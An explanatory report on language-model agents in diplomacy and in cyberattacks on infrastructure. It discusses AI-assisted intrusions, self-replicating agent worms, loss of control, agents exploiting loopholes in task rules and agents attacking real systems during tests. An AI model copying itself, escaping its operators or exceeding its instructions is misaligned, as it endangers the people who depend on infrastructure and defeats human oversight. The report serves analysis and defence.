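# Autonomous Language-Model Agents in International Affairs and in Cyberattacks on Infrastructure

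## What proactive agents are and how they differ from earlier automated tools

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, directs other software to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model on its own only produces text. When it is connected to a web browser, a place to run code, a store of notes and a program that carries out its written instructions, it can do research, write software, send messages and respond to what comes back, for hours or days, with little human direction. Companies sell agents mainly for programming and office work, but agents can also gather intelligence, help prepare a negotiation or break into a computer network, so people who study relations between states now study them too. Much of the worry concerns critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, fuel,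 health care and communications, whose failure endangers a society.

Writers on the subject often call agents proactive, meaning that an agent chooses and starts the next step toward a goal without a new instruction for each one. The term applies regardless of where the goal came from. In current systems, the goal comes from the agent's operator, which can be a person, a group or a state.

### How an agent works

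*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent of this kind as a language model combined with "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. The model and scaffolding work in a loop.

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry wants a briefing on how the members of a United Nations committee are likely to vote on a draft resolution. The official types in the goal, and the scaffolding passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model writes a plan to collect past votes, look for recent statements, compare the two and write the briefing. It then produces a line in a fixed format that names a tool and a request, such as a search of voting records. The scaffolding recognises the line, runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. If the records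 for three countries are missing, the model can change the plan and request a search for those governments' speeches instead. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, or until the operator or a preset limit stops it.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe the same loop in cyber operations, where an agent can chain together dozens of actions without human input. The model has access to earlier steps only through the text that the scaffolding feeds it, so agents keep notes. Reid and colleagues warn that as this text grows, an agent may lose earlier instructions or drift from its objective.

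The loop doesn't require a person. An operator can add one by having the scaffolding hold certain actions, such as sending a message to another government, until someone approves them. This is called having a human in the loop. Waiting for approval takes time, and people use agents in large part to save time, so operators always have a reason to remove the approval steps.

A product can contain a language model without being an agent. In what Reid and colleagues call a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills in the content of each. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, not that the underlying process resembles human thought.

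### Components, autonomy and the origin of goals

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper, divides an agent into four components. A perception module takes in outside data, such as text, code, images or sensor readings. A cognitive module, with the language model at its core, sets intermediate goals, plans and decides. An action module carries out those decisions through software tools or, in a robot, physical parts. A learning module adjusts the agent's behaviour based on earlier results, for instance by reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards some behaviours and penalises others.

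Perception, cognition and action correspond closely to the loop, but the learning module fits today's agents less well. Developers mostly apply reinforcement learning before an agent is deployed. An agent that seems to learn during a task is usually just recording in text that an approach failed, and the model later processes the note. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model agents in cyberattacks, lists memory as a component where Rickli and Knappe list learning. Memory is probably the better description.

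Rickli and Knappe also separate autonomy from agency. Autonomy is "the power to act and make decisions independently". Agency also requires a system to adapt as it pursues goals in complicated surroundings with little supervision. A system has more agency as its environment and goals grow more complex, as it does more of the work independently, and as it adapts better. A system can therefore be autonomous but have very little agency. For example, nobody steers a computer worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, after its release, but it can do only what its programmers wrote into it. People who discuss "autonomous cyber weapons" tend to conflate the two properties, although defenders have faced software that runs without human control for decades and adaptive software only recently.

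Rickli and Knappe also distinguish AI systems by where their goals come from. A system reflects human agency if people set the broad goals that govern its behaviour, and machine agency if it generates those goals itself. They place all current agents in the first category, because people exercise their own agency when they delegate to a machine. This seems right for broad goals, but it leaves out the many smaller goals that an agent produces in pursuing a broad one, which its operator may never see. An official who asks an agent for another government's negotiating position has set a human goal, but may be appalled if the agent's plan includes breaking into that government's email.

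### Worms, contest programs and chatbots

Automation in cyberattacks is much older than language models, so claims that agents are new should be tested against earlier tools. Three kinds make the best comparison: the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017; the programs that competed in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US military research agency DARPA; and chatbots that give hacking advice but cannot act on it.

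| Tool | Who picks the target | What happens when a step fails | How general the skill is | What one more attack costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | The code, by trying whatever machines it can reach | It tries another method from a preset list, or moves on | Only the methods its authors built in | Almost nothing |
| Cyber Grand Challenge program | The organisers, who chose the opponents and the software | It relies on techniques its makers built in; no person may help | Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in one simplified operating system | Computing time inside the contest; new engineering outside it |
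| Advice-only chatbot | A person | The person describes the failure and asks again | Broad knowledge, no means of acting | A person's time at every step |
| Language-model agent | Usually the operator, though the agent can pick targets along the way | The model processes the error and tries something else, with mixed success | Broad: the same agent can do research, write code or attack a network | Computing time, or nothing if the attacker steals it |

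The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017, locking computers and demanding a ransom. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service suffered badly although nobody had singled it out. Trend Micro's *Massive WannaCry/Wcry Ransomware Attack Hits Various Countries* describes how the worm found victims by scanning the local network and then random addresses on the internet. It relied on a single flaw in older versions of Windows, so machines with the fix Microsoft had released on 14 March were safe. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm, which had no way to respond and stopped locking devices.

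NotPetya, released in June 2017, could move through a network in several ways, which are listed in an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya* (2017) shows that when some of these methods failed, the worm tried others. Some older tools could therefore continue past a first obstacle, but NotPetya's developers had written all of its methods in advance.

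Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, call a worm's fixed list of attacks *encoded logic*. They contrast it with *generated logic*, where a language model examines each machine and then works out an attack for it. They argue that defenders have until now been able to halt worms by patching a finite set of software flaws. This is truer of WannaCry than of NotPetya, which also spread through legitimate Windows administration tools that no patch removes. Still, a defender who knows every method on a worm's list can block them all, and this defence doesn't work against an agent because it has no fixed list.

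The Cyber Grand Challenge programs came closer to adapting. DARPA wanted machines that could find and repair software flaws without people. Its *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes a final in which seven systems attacked and defended custom software on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported a budget of $55 million and said the teams prepared for two years. The programs handled software that was new to them and even found flaws that the designers had not planted. They solved real problems, but in a very restricted environment. *Rise of the HaCRS (2017)* explains that the contest's operating system offered programs just seven basic operations to make analysis simpler.

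The winner, a system named Mayhem, crashed partway through and did nothing for most of the later rounds before it recovered, according to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*. It then finished last of 15 in a tournament against human teams. The programme's manager, Mike Walker, had told DARPA (2016) that any other finish "would be shocking".

Unlike earlier tools, chatbots had broad knowledge but no means of acting on it. *AutoAttacker (2024)* makes this criticism of PentestGPT, a system that used a language model to guide security testers. The tester had to type in each command the model suggested, copy back the result, and ask what to do next. If a step failed, the tester could report it and get another suggestion. But the tester had to be present throughout, so a hundred attacks took roughly a hundred times the labour of one.

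An agent doesn't need a person to relay its output. It has a chatbot's breadth, runs unattended like a worm, and can respond to failure. If an operation has 30 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, a tool that stops at the first failure completes the operation about 21% of the time (0.95^30). One independent second attempt at each step would raise the success rate per step to 99.75% and the completion rate to about 93%. The real gain is smaller because second attempts are not independent, and an agent that has misread a network will often misread it again. Even so, a moderately skilled agent that can recover from failures can outperform a highly skilled one that can't.

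How well agents recover from errors has been changing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not get past simple errors without help. It concluded that they could not reliably carry out long attacks alone. Testing soon made that conclusion outdated. By July, Csernatoni and Pawlak could cite a model that had completed a 32-step simulated intrusion from start to finish, though they still counted error recovery among the weaknesses of the most advanced systems.

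Agents make tailored attacks cheaper, whereas worms were already cheap. According to Guan and colleagues, expert teams could fit an attack to a particular system, but only slowly and at high cost, while worms reached huge numbers of machines, but only those with the right flaw. Xu and colleagues cite a system that gained a first foothold on a target in 200 to 400 seconds, for 30 to 60 US cents a run, and succeeded 60% of the time. Each success therefore cost between 50 cents and a dollar, which is very little but still more than WannaCry's creators paid for one more victim.

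Guan and colleagues built a worm to test whether one program could do both. It ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. It used the computing power of the machines it had taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. On an isolated network of 33 machines, which the researchers had seeded with common weaknesses, it copied itself to about 20 on average over seven days. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. A worm of this kind could leave victims days to install a fix, compared with the two months that WannaCry's victims had.

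Target selection has changed least. People chose the targets even in the 2025 espionage campaign that attackers ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to a summary by Legis1. An agent makes many smaller choices within its assigned target, such as which machine to try next, and a worm like Guan's makes all of them. An agent can choose machines based on what they are and what they hold, whereas WannaCry picked addresses at random.

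The generality of language-model agents is also why this report covers both diplomacy and cyberattacks. Earlier malware such as NotPetya could not draft a treaty. An agent that compiles a voting briefing and one that probes a power company's network may use the same model and much the same scaffolding, with different tools and a different goal.

### Three meanings of "actor"

Csernatoni and Pawlak write that such systems can increasingly function as actors themselves. Whether that is true depends on what "actor" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

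An agent can be an *instrument* of a state. An intelligence service gives it a purpose and a target, and the agent does work that staff or conventional malware would otherwise do. The state is still the actor, but the agent changes how much it can do with a given number of people. Evidence of this use comes from observed operations as well as tests.

An agent can also be a *delegate* with standing authority. A government authorises a class of actions in advance, such as responding to intrusions or bargaining over terms within set limits, and does not review each one. Rickli and Knappe compare agents to estate agents, who act for a client within the authority the client has granted. The comparison is inexact, because someone dealing with an estate agent can ask to see the authorisation, whereas a government affected by an agent's action may be unable to tell whether anyone decided to take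 it.

The number of agents also makes supervision harder. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people were behind these accounts, or nearly 90 agents per person. No one can review everything that 90 busy agents do. There is less evidence about delegation between states than about instruments, and it comes mostly from experiments in which models make simulated decisions.

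Finally, an agent might act *beyond anyone's instructions*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate (2026)* distinguishes people deliberately releasing self-copying agents from agents copying themselves on their own initiative. The second is a form of loss of control, in which an agent acts against its operator's wishes and nobody can readily stop it. The paper notes that advanced agents have attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests. It adds that a runaway system would first have to take or rebuild its own model files and find enough specialised hardware to run them. Smaller models that anyone can download are lowering that barrier.

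An agent can exceed its instructions without having goals of its own, by pursuing an assigned goal in a way that its operator would have forbidden. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that reinforcement learning produces agents that are indifferent to the means they use, and they cite US government work in which agents exploited loopholes in the rules around a task. The evidence consists of controlled tests and a few incidents in which agents under test attacked real systems, such as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

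NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but did damage around the world. US prosecutors allege in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* that Russian military intelligence officers designed it to spread indiscriminately, and they call the result "entirely foreseeable". On that account, NotPetya was a tool whose makers did not care whom else it hurt. Harm far from the intended target is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that an agent has escaped anyone's control.

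### The kill chain, and the gap between offices and equipment

Security specialists often describe an attack by means of the *cyber kill chain*, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns about the target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares malicious code.
3. Delivery: the code reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the code takes advantage of a flaw in order to run.
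5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for sending instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing files or destroying them.

The model appeals to defenders because breaking any one link should stop the attack. Xu and colleagues report that the major AI companies now use it to evaluate their own AI models, which lets them examine the stages at which an AI model gives an attacker real help.

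Agents do not fit the model neatly. Csernatoni and Pawlak observe that it was based on human attackers working through the stages in order, whereas an agent's loop can return to reconnaissance whenever something fails. The command-and-control link also matters less if the attacking software makes its own decisions. The worm that Guan and colleagues built spread its reasoning across the machines it had infected, so defenders could not have halted it by cutting one central channel.

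A greater difficulty for anyone interested in infrastructure is that the last stage covers too much. A power or water company runs office computers for email, billing and records, and *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. An attacker who breaks into the office network gets documents and perhaps a way into other systems. To disrupt the equipment, the attacker must also reach the control computers, which a careful company keeps separate from the office network, and know enough about that particular plant to issue commands that have the intended effect.

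Cyberattacks have already disrupted both hospitals and power grids. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announcement, which sets out allegations, not convictions, says that NotPetya caused a hospital group in Pennsylvania to lose patient histories and laboratory records. Its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems were down for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. The department also accuses the officers of attacking Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 and December 2016. Assistant Attorney General John Demers called those the first reported destructive malware attacks on the control systems of civilian critical infrastructure. The 2016 attack left about a fifth of Kyiv without power for an hour.

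Attacking equipment is harder than attacking office networks, but it does not always do more harm. WannaCry touched no pumps or switches, yet the National Audit Office cites an estimate that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled medical appointments in England. It disrupted 80 hospital trusts, 46 of which were not infected. Some of these had switched off email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. So an agent that can only get into office networks is already a danger to essential services. This does not mean the agent could cause a blackout, and a test on a simulated office network cannot show that it could.

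States have long had skilled hackers, but cyberattacks have rarely caused large physical effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what an operation will do, the secrecy rules attackers work under, and a shortage of experts who can mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Agents most directly affect the shortage of experts. Skill at breaking into networks does little to help attackers predict how a particular substation will respond to a false command.

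## The argument that autonomous cyber weapons could cripple infrastructure

Cyberattacks on power grids have been rare partly because few people can carry them out. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that software could soon do the whole job, and that a state which built such software might then be unable to stop it. The two authors, both at the Australian National University, define a Military AI Cyber Agent as a fully autonomous agent that plans and executes cyber operations. Their argument, from June 2025, runs as follows:

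1. AI tools already serve nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so a state could soon combine them into one agent that conducts an attack from start to finish.
2. States have reasons to build such agents and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water.
3. Software can copy and spread itself, so a military cyber agent lacks the supply limits of a physical weapon, which stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition.
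4. Losing control of one could therefore be catastrophic.

In Dubber and Lazar's account, a government supplies the harmful goal, and the agent only has to keep pursuing it after the government has lost the means to call it off. This requires much less than most earlier warnings about AI escaping human control, which involved a future superintelligence with goals of its own. However, Dubber and Lazar set a high bar for "catastrophic", one that no cyberattack has come anywhere near. Under the definition they borrow from the American judge Richard Posner, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, is at the lower end of the scale.

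### An agent told to disrupt an election

Dubber and Lazar imagine a state that gives its agent a single instruction, to disrupt another country's elections. The agent targets the electoral commission, breaks into its network and identifies the machines that hold the voter registration data. It infers from stolen documents that the commission prints its polling rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the data and the backups eight days before the vote.

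People made only the first decision. The agent picked the victim, the type of damage and the date, which are all political choices. A foreign minister might have preferred a quiet leak, or might have called the operation off when the polls shifted, but the agent had no reason to ask. In the kill chain, these choices belong to the last stage, actions on objectives, and Dubber and Lazar conceded that this stage was the weakest in 2025. They thought someone could build a reliable planning component for it, but did not claim that anyone had.

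The example also stops short of the paper's main subject. The commission loses records, and no pump or switch does anything unusual.

### AI tools at each stage of an attack

Dubber and Lazar cite at least one AI tool for every stage of the kill chain, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. It is strongest for reconnaissance, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units were using language models for tasks such as translating documents and processing stolen mailboxes. For command and control, they rely on a research prototype from 2022. For actions on objectives, they rely on hacking contests, which they admit are much tidier than real networks.

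Proponents of this argument conclude that the remaining problem was integrating the separate skills an attack requires. This understates the difficulty, because integration was most of what agents were bad at in 2025. An agent that can write a convincing email and find a flaw in a server may still lose track, forty steps later, of which password opened which machine.

Later tests have nonetheless strengthened this premise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack and defence. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The network was small and undefended, and the testers had already given the model access to it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of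 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, with their safeguards switched off, also solved a harder range in which the designers had not planted any route for an attacker.

Dubber and Lazar expected a builder to assemble separate modules for research, coding, deception and planning, but in AISI's tests a single general-purpose model did the planning and the technical work. Dubber and Lazar knew of no fully autonomous case when they wrote, but reports of fully automated attacks appeared in 2026.

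### Why a state would build one

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons a state might use autonomous cyber weapons. Attacking a country's electricity or water supply puts pressure on its government through its citizens, and a small country without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy cuts off its leaders. They add that governments will deploy these agents before testing them properly, for fear of falling behind their rivals.

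Two cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid, which US prosecutors blame on Russian officers, support part of this argument. But people ran those attacks, and Dubber and Lazar cite no government programme to replace human operators with autonomous agents.

Coercion is also an odd reason to build a weapon that nobody can recall, because it depends on the attacker offering to stop. A government whose cities have lost power has little reason to give in if the attacker can't call the agent off. Threats are also difficult because a state that reveals how it would get in allows the other side to fix the vulnerability. An agent might help with this second problem, since a state could advertise a weapon that finds its own way in without disclosing any particular route.

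It is more plausible that a state would release an autonomous cyber weapon out of carelessness than as a deliberate strategy. If the US account of NotPetya is right, military officers have already released a self-spreading worm with little concern for where it went. That would be a precedent for reckless release, but it is still conjecture that states will build fully autonomous agents and use them to attack power stations.

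### Copying and spreading

Dubber and Lazar accept that a model in a single data centre is as fragile as a single physical weapon. They argue that the danger begins when the agent copies itself, because defenders must then find every copy, including those in networks whose owners barely know what is connected to them. They add that the agent could also use distributed computing, splitting its model into pieces that run on machines in different countries. It would keep spares of each piece so that the network could replace whatever defenders removed.

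They also concede that this design puts "real limits on responsiveness and stealth", because the pieces of a split model have to exchange data while it runs, and delays and limited bandwidth on unreliable internet connections slow everything down. They call this an engineering hurdle and expect such agents to lag current capability by a few years, particularly if a rich state is paying.

Experiments since then have mostly tested whole copies, and results have improved quickly. In September 2025, *SOCK* (2025), a self-replication benchmark, recorded successes on 26 of 40 combinations of model and task across eight models. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the benchmark's definition of self-replication includes copying a file on the same machine.

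*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which the group Palisade Research released in May 2026, set a much harder test. An agent had to break into a server, install a copy of a model there and get the copy running:

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
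| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own files, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

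As in an epidemic, such copies would multiply outside a laboratory only if each produced more than one successor on average. When Palisade set copies of its largest Qwen model to attack a second server, they succeeded 9% of the time, so each would need about 11 suitable targets to replace itself. The experimenters supplied targets that the agent knew where to find, each with one simple flaw, no defences and the specialised processors that a model needs. Few servers on the internet have such processors, and the paper suggests that finding vulnerable ones among them is probably the main obstacle to spreading outside the laboratory.

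The worm that Guan and colleagues built avoids the distributed-computing problem because its model fits on a single graphics processor and never has to be split up. In 15 experiments, the worm gained administrator-level control of an average of 23 of the 33 machines and copied itself through as many as seven generations. However, this design requires a weaker model. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models, though, need far more hardware than one processor. A state could also use its own model.

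Nobody has tested whether a population of copies could survive a determined effort to remove it. Guan and colleagues deliberately left concealment out of their worm and built in features to contain its spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the worm as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that defenders could still stop it by isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials and patching flaws. They would have to act quickly, because each copy in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while the paper cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

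According to Dubber and Lazar, a state could lose control of an agent if a deployment went wrong or if the agent copied itself out of the laboratory before deployment. The evidence on the second route is mixed. The Palisade paper cites one study in which over half the models tested tried to replicate under pressure from experimenters. It also notes that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A botched deployment seems more likely, because an agent designed to spread does not need any inclination to escape.

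### Too fragile, or too large to hide?

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on these weapons would hold, and they also answer two technical objections.

One objection is that an unsupervised agent would be too fragile to get far. Models mishandle unusual inputs, and an enemy will feed them deceptive ones. The agent might stall, attack the wrong system or expose itself to a counterattack. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because machines communicate in fixed, labeled formats. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without any adaptive logic.

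This reply is only partly convincing. Labels help an agent identify a machine, but not work out which of a thousand servers matters or whether a tempting one is a trap. WannaCry is also an awkward example, since one researcher stopped it by activating its kill switch. Simple worms do well when almost any victim will do, but disabling a chosen target is a different task.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a better answer, arguing that attackers can tolerate constant failure if each attempt costs almost nothing. But this argument is about criminals who want the largest total profit from many victims. The paper explicitly sets aside attackers who want to do as much damage as possible to one valuable target. A state that wants to black out a particular city on a particular night can't tolerate failures so easily, and each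 failure may alert the defenders.

Guan and colleagues give the most useful evidence on fragility. They report that small models retry attacks that have already failed, lose passwords they have found, and write code with errors. Their worm spread anyway because its scaffolding supplied much of the information the model lacked. So an agent can be quite fragile and still do well against weak, undefended machines. It is unknown how it would fare against people trying to mislead it.

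The other objection is that large models make large files, and moving them should attract attention. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time, as in the 2024 leak at the telephone company AT&T. An agent could also place its full model only on machines with spare capacity and leave very small programs everywhere else.

Outside experts raised the same objection to the Palisade experiment, in which the largest model took up about 119 gigabytes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, dismissed the idea that a model as powerful as Mythos could copy itself, citing the resources it would need. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the Palisade agent "more a worm with a planner attached".

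Size is a serious limit for the most powerful models but less so for small ones. Guan's worm used much the same arrangement that Dubber and Lazar describe, with the model running on the better-equipped machines and the other infected devices sending it queries, but nobody was defending the network it infected. A running model keeps a processor busy, which the machine's owner may notice even after the file transfer is over. Defenders also have fewer machines to look for, because devices that depend on a model elsewhere are far less dangerous without it.

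### From a network to a blackout

An agent that spread widely and stayed hidden would still have to use its access to cause physical effects. The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 is a good example of what that requires.

CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of operational technology, describes how attackers compromised three electricity distribution companies and opened the breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations. The power was off for several hours. The first public figure, from one company, was about 80,000 customers without power. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, put the eventual total at about 225,000.

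The attack took far longer to prepare than to carry out. According to CyOTE, preparation began as early as May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access. *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, dates the start of reconnaissance to about six months before the blackout. The attackers used that time to learn how the control networks worked, then struck within a 30-minute period, with people operating the breakers remotely.

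Much of that effort went into details that would not carry over to another site. Office networks resemble one another because most companies buy the same few operating systems and email programs, but industrial sites vary much more. Two waterworks may use different makes of controller, and even if they use the same make, each site's engineers will have connected and labelled the equipment in their own way. A command that closes a valve at one may do nothing at the other. An agent that copies itself into a hundred plants therefore still has to learn how each one is set up.

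Engineers also expect equipment and operators to fail, so they install protection. Relays disconnect an overloaded line, and relief valves release excess pressure, often without instructions from the main control computers. An attacker who sends a dangerous command may therefore cause only a shutdown. Customers still lose their supply, but operators can restart undamaged equipment.

Staff can also take over by hand. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes operators who went on site and switched from automatic to manual control. This restored power within hours, although Hunton notes that the grid operators remained constrained for a substantial period afterwards. But Dubber and Lazar observe that infrastructure often lacks such fallbacks, largely because of their cost, and recommend building more of them.

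Agents have begun to help with the early part of this work. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, using Claude for much of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that Claude identified a gateway to the utility's operational technology within hours, although the attacker had shown no knowledge of such systems. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the controls. It concluded that AI makes operational technology easier for intruders to notice but gives them no new means of manipulating it. The company also said it had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

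An agent has gone further in a simulated attack on Cooling Tower, an AISI range that focuses on operational technology. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could draw no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. This strengthens the case that an agent can get from an office network to a control system without help, although the simulation had no defenders.

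To be a catastrophe by Posner's definition, an attack would have to cause outages for weeks across a much wider area than the Ukrainian blackout, or damage equipment that takes a long time to replace. Dubber and Lazar argue that many copies of an agent could do this by attacking many sites and returning after defenders remove them. But each copy would have to learn its own plant, as the attackers in Ukraine did over about six months. If agents could do that reliably, the shortage of skilled attackers would no longer protect the grid. The closest evidence so far that they could is those three successes at one simulated plant.

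## How agents could change relations between states

Agents could make war between states more likely even if they never cause a blackout. Scholars of international security usually discuss this danger in terms of strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the term for a situation in which rivals see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose to. War is still possible, but fear of what will happen if they wait does not push either side to strike first.

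Horowitz thinks it is too early to measure how AI affects stability between nuclear powers, and there is even less evidence about agents. Most of the case that agents could change relations between states therefore rests on proposed mechanisms, any of which could fail at some step.

### Decisions at machine speed

Suppose one government lets agents respond to a rival's moves within seconds. The rival's officials can't keep up, so they automate their responses too. Both sides then drop approval steps, because pausing for review gives the other an advantage. The agents could go through several more exchanges before a minister reads about the first.

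*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) offers hypotheses about a future in which governments compete through AI models that mostly play against other governments' models. Mazarr gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. The results suggested that such agents would exchange dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. Even models that considered the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral toward conflict. Leaders might become "helpless observers", afraid to take back control because the contest was moving too fast for them.

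Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a few scenarios and models. The models' training data also presumably included a good deal of writing about escalation, so they may have been reproducing familiar stories about crises.

The main reason to doubt that states will delegate decisions to agents for speed is that leaders dislike losing control. Horowitz points out that governments avoid limiting their own options in a conflict, and that militaries test weapons strictly because they want them to work. Speed is also no advantage in most diplomacy, such as fisheries disputes. Delegation is more plausible in cyber defence, where an intruder can do a lot of damage before the responsible official can respond.

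A leader can keep formal control of a decision but in practice leave it to a machine, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz expects it to be worst while a technology is new and people overrate it, and to ease with experience. Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how militaries treat AI advice is still limited.

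### Misread signals

SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva on what could go wrong when agents interact. In one scenario, one state deploys an agent to break into networks and another deploys one to protect them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive intrusions succeed more often, and the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than blocking. Each government sees the other's behaviour getting worse and mistakes this for a decision to escalate.

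The essay cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped erase about $1 trillion in US stock market value in roughly 15 minutes. The market recovered, but a government can't undo an attack on another country. SIPRI also warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would not reveal. In one experiment, populations of language models developed shared social conventions without central coordination.

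The cyber scenario depends on agents that learn while they are in use. Today's agents mostly only keep notes, so a spiral of this kind would probably develop over repeated operations, giving people some chance to notice it. A simple mistake could cause trouble faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that military rivals may interpret errors as deliberate acts. Rickli and Knappe are especially concerned about hostile acts short of armed conflict, which they expect agents to misinterpret and which states often make ambiguous on purpose.

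However, people also misread signals, and this seldom leads to war. The United States responded to NotPetya with criminal charges, not force. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider concluded from experiments and wargames that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence" (quoted in Alnajar's review of the book that contains Mazarr's chapter). If Schneider is right, an agent that raises a false alarm is less dangerous than one that persuades a government it would win a war easily.

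### Cheaper attack or cheaper defence

The offence–defence balance is the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. When attacking takes fewer resources, states feel less safe and have more reason to act early.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that agents help attackers more than defenders because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers. It cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Defenders also benefit from this growth. Software makers can use the same models to find the flaws an intruder would, and they have the source code and can start looking before the product is released.

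An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that AI should make the least difference when states attack large, well-funded targets, because large organisations have the most to lose and produce more data about their own networks, which improves automated detection. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, expects county water utilities and regional hospitals to remain exposed for years because they run software that nobody has time to patch.

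Both accounts could be right. In that case, a state that can't get into a rival's military networks would find it relatively easier to attack the rival's hospitals, and agents would affect who is harmed in a conflict more than they affect its outcome. Rickli and Knappe think the overall balance "could tilt either way".

### Small states and private groups

If agents make up for the shortage of skilled hackers, more states and private groups could run serious cyber campaigns, and any of them could provoke a crisis between larger powers. Rickli and Knappe add that even unreliable agents are good enough for terrorists and criminals. IAPS estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a lead in this field may not last long.

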